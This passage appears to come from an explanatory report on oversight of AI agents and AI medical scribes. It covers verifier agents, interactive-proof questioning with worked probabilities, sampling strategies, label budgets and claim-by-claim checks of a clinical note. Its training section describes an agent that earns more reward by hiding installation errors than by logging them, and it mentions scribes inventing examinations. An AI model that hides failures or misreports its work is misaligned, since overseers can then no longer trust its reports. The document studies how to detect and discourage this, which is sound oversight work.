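Reviewers also need to know what to check and when to stop. In *VeriCUA* (a separate system with the same name), Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4 tried to compare all the slides and never reached a verdict. A much smaller model that had practised such checks looked for one slide without notes, found it and stopped. Across three sets of tasks, with the same tools, three models without this training, from a fairly small one up to GPT-5.4, judged the outcome correctly about 68% to 70% of the time. Two even smaller ones reached 62% and 51%. The best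 trained model reached 74% and used roughly half as much computation for its checks as GPT-5.4. However, checking can change the state of the computer, so a second reviewer may not find what the first one saw.

Another approach is to turn the log into a readable report that links every entry to its place in the log. Vineis and colleagues separate the agent's own reflections from what its tools returned, and flag any requirement that the agent treated as settled without either kind of evidence. For one type of agent, their reports reproduced 90% of the entries that a human annotator had made from the same logs, compared with 7.5% for a language model that filled in the same form in a single attempt. Their method reproduced only 64% on logs that contained mainly the agent's reasoning and few tool results. The reports do not show whether the agent's final answer is right.

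### Someone else who was there

Another participant can supply facts that no device captured, as patients do when they read their own notes. A second account adds less when the same cause could have misled both people. Suppose a clinician and a patient would each overlook a certain false line one time in five. If they err independently, both will overlook it one time in 25. But if the line is false because an interpreter misled them both, the second check may add nothing.

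Reviewers should therefore ask what the person remembers before showing them the account. Asking soon after the event also helps, since memories fade. If the person's memory conflicts with a line in the account, the reviewer knows the line is in doubt, but may still need other evidence to decide which is right.

### Questioning the AI

A reviewer can also question the AI that made the claim. The September 2026 analysis *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when the AI's answers are good enough for the reviewer to accept the claim. It treats the exchange as an interactive proof, a computer science concept in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who checks selected details. Here the prover is a language model, and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

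Suppose an AI claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for instance that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, the AI cites the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each correctly performed check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a problem, whatever the AI answers.

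Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every mistake by the person lets a false claim through. The probability that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For *n* checks, this number is raised to the power *n*, so the risk shrinks quickly. But a true claim must also pass every check, and in the worst case any mistake leads to its rejection. If the AI always answers adequately, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least *cⁿ*. The table assumes *q* is one half.

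| Checks | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 95%) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 95%) | False claim accepted, at most (*c* = 99%) | True claim accepted, at least (*c* = 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% | 12.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.1% | 90.4% |

Suppose the reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Any number of checks from five to ten guarantees both if *c* is 99%, but no number does if *c* is 95%. Small, easy checks may therefore be better than one demanding check, but only if the person is much less likely to get each of them wrong.

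Weak checks must be repeated many more times. If the schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, a random check is only guaranteed a 0.9% chance of catching a conflict in a bad schedule. The organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would show whether the schedule has a conflict.

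The task has to determine the value of *q*, as the fixed records and the random choice do in the schedule example. If an AI can invent an answer that the reviewer cannot compare with anything, *q* is 1, and so is the result of the formula. Asking more questions about what the patient said when the recording cut out would then provide no guarantee.

Nobody has yet tested the method with human reviewers. The researchers examined conversations in which one language model questioned another freely, without the prescribed checks. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the other model's false first answers and 67% of its true ones. On a harder test, it accepted 32% of the false answers and only 25% of the true ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right.

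### Checking a sample

A reviewer who cannot check everything has to choose. Suppose an account makes 40 claims, two of them false, and the reviewer has time to check ten against a full record. If the reviewer picks at random, the probability of missing both false claims is

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

The reviewer therefore finds at least one about 44% of the time and both only 6%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40 claims.

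Checking the riskiest claims first can help a lot. In a medical note, these might be doses, allergies and physical examinations. The result depends on how likely the reviewer is to pick each false claim as one of the ten. If we treat the two false claims as independent, the chances are as follows.

| Chance that a given false claim is among the ten | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
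| 25% (no better than random) | 44% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% |

As the first row shows, a reviewer with a poor idea of which claims are risky does worse than one with no idea. A reviewer who checks only risky claims also never learns about errors in the others. One compromise is to check eight of the ten riskiest claims and two random ones from the other 30. In the 70% case, this lowers the chance of finding an error from 91% to 83%. But over 100 such notes, the random checks should find about four false claims that the reviewer had considered safe, which could help the reviewer choose better what to check.

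Hospitals can sample whole notes in the same way. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 notes. In a random sample of that size, an error rate of 5.3% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The margin would be nearly the same for a hospital with a million notes. However, the sample would not show which of the unrated notes contained errors.

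### Mixing full and partial observation in training

Showing graders some runs in full can also change which behavior training rewards. In the CUDA example, hiding errors looked worth 4.5 points on average and logging them 3.5, although hiding them was really worth only 3. If graders saw a share *f* of the runs in full, hiding errors would earn 4.5 − 1.5*f*, which is less than 3.5 only if *f* is more than two-thirds.

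Graders could check fewer runs if they imposed an extra penalty for every hidden failure they discovered. The installation fails half the time, so if they fully observe a fraction *f* of runs, a penalty of *P* points lowers the average score by another 0.5*fP*. With a penalty of 37 points, fully observing just over 5% of runs is enough. Imposing such a large penalty by mistake would do a lot of damage, so the full record must settle whether the agent hid an error.

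In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between a few accurate labels and many cheap ones. A label is the answer a model learns from, here yes or no. They assumed an accurate label costs $1 and a cheap one 10 cents. A small language model produced the cheap labels, and a larger model trained first on those and then on the accurate ones.

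| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels were best for small budgets, accurate labels for large ones, and a mixture for those in between. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but they used only about half the money. Accuracy at this budget was 79% when the researchers bought accurate labels for the cases where the partly trained model was least certain, which is a small gain given how much the results varied.

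The cheap labels in this experiment came from a less capable model, so they reflect a gap in skill. A gap in information may be harder to correct for, because graders who lack the same information can all make the same mistake. If a failure doesn't appear in the log, everyone who sees only the log may rate the work too highly, and more such grades would repeat the error. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) finds that, in its statistical model, the estimate is not guaranteed to approach the truth if the share of accurate labels is negligible, however much other data there is.

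Later work also supports mixing different kinds of labels. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapted hate-speech detectors to new collections of posts. With 200 human labels alone, a detector scored a hateful post above a harmless one 76.5% of the time on average. Adding labels about which a language model was confident raised this to 86.5%. Choosing which posts people should label also helped. Of the human labels on the chosen posts, 27.3% replaced a wrong machine label, compared with 19.1% for posts picked at random. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) similarly sends uncertain cases to experts so that the total error stays below a chosen level. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks that no specialist can judge as a whole, but where many can rule out particular answers. It combines their partial labels with a few complete ones.

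An AI's uncertainty is a less useful guide to what needs review when the AI is confidently wrong. An examination invented by an AI scribe can look like a real one, so the reviewer should be given a random sample of records as well.

### One note, claim by claim

What a reviewer needs depends on the claim. Here is an invented note of a cardiology visit, drafted from audio:

"No chest pain. Takes lercanidipine 10 mg daily. No known drug allergies. Lungs clear. Blood pressure 134/82. Heart tracing done today. Palpitations probably due to anxiety. Advice: continue chemotherapy."

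The last line is a real example from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, which describes a scribe that wrote it after a patient talked about their history of cancer.

| Claim | Context that would help settle it | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | Audio of the patient's answer | Whether the patient left something out |
| Takes lercanidipine 10 mg daily | A picture of the box, or the pharmacy's record | Whether the patient takes it |
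| No known drug allergies | Audio of the answer, earlier charts and pharmacy records | A reaction that nobody reported |
| Lungs clear | Video of the examination | What the clinician heard |
| Blood pressure 134/82 | The monitor's stored reading | Whether the cuff was on properly |
| Heart tracing done today | The dated tracing | Whether anyone has looked at it |
| Palpitations probably due to anxiety | Audio of the clinician's opinion | Whether the opinion is right, which may take further tests |
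| Advice: continue chemotherapy | Audio showing who mentioned chemotherapy and why | Nothing, if the audio is complete |

The table covers only what the note contains. If the patient also mentioned fainting last week and the note left it out, a reviewer who checked all eight claims would not discover it.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Suppose the clinician listened to the patient's lungs in silence and the hospital has only the audio recording. A later reviewer cannot tell whether the examination took place, but can say that the recording contains no evidence of it. *EVIDENT* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents by scoring an answer's correctness separately from whether the agent saw the evidence for it.

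Reviewers also need a way to withhold a verdict. In the interactive-proof method, a claim that runs out of rounds counts as rejected, which means only that the reviewer did not accept it. The analysis suggests telling users whether a check failed or time ran out. In training, a developer who treats every undecided run as a failure may teach an agent to put its effort into producing proof, which is the overjustification problem again.

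If there was a witness, the reviewer can defer to them on what happened, but should first consider what the witness was able to notice. The clinician knows what the lungs sounded like, but a patient who spoke through an interpreter may know better than the clinician what the patient said. The reviewer should record what the witness says as that person's recollection, with a name and date, so that later readers don't mistake it for something on the recording. Appeal courts take similar care when they use a settled statement of the evidence in place of a transcript.

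If the recording missed the patient's reply about allergies, the reviewer has no more basis for deleting "aspirin allergy" from the note than for leaving it in, and deleting it may be more dangerous. The reviewer should mark the allergy as unconfirmed, and someone should ask the patient before anyone prescribes aspirin.
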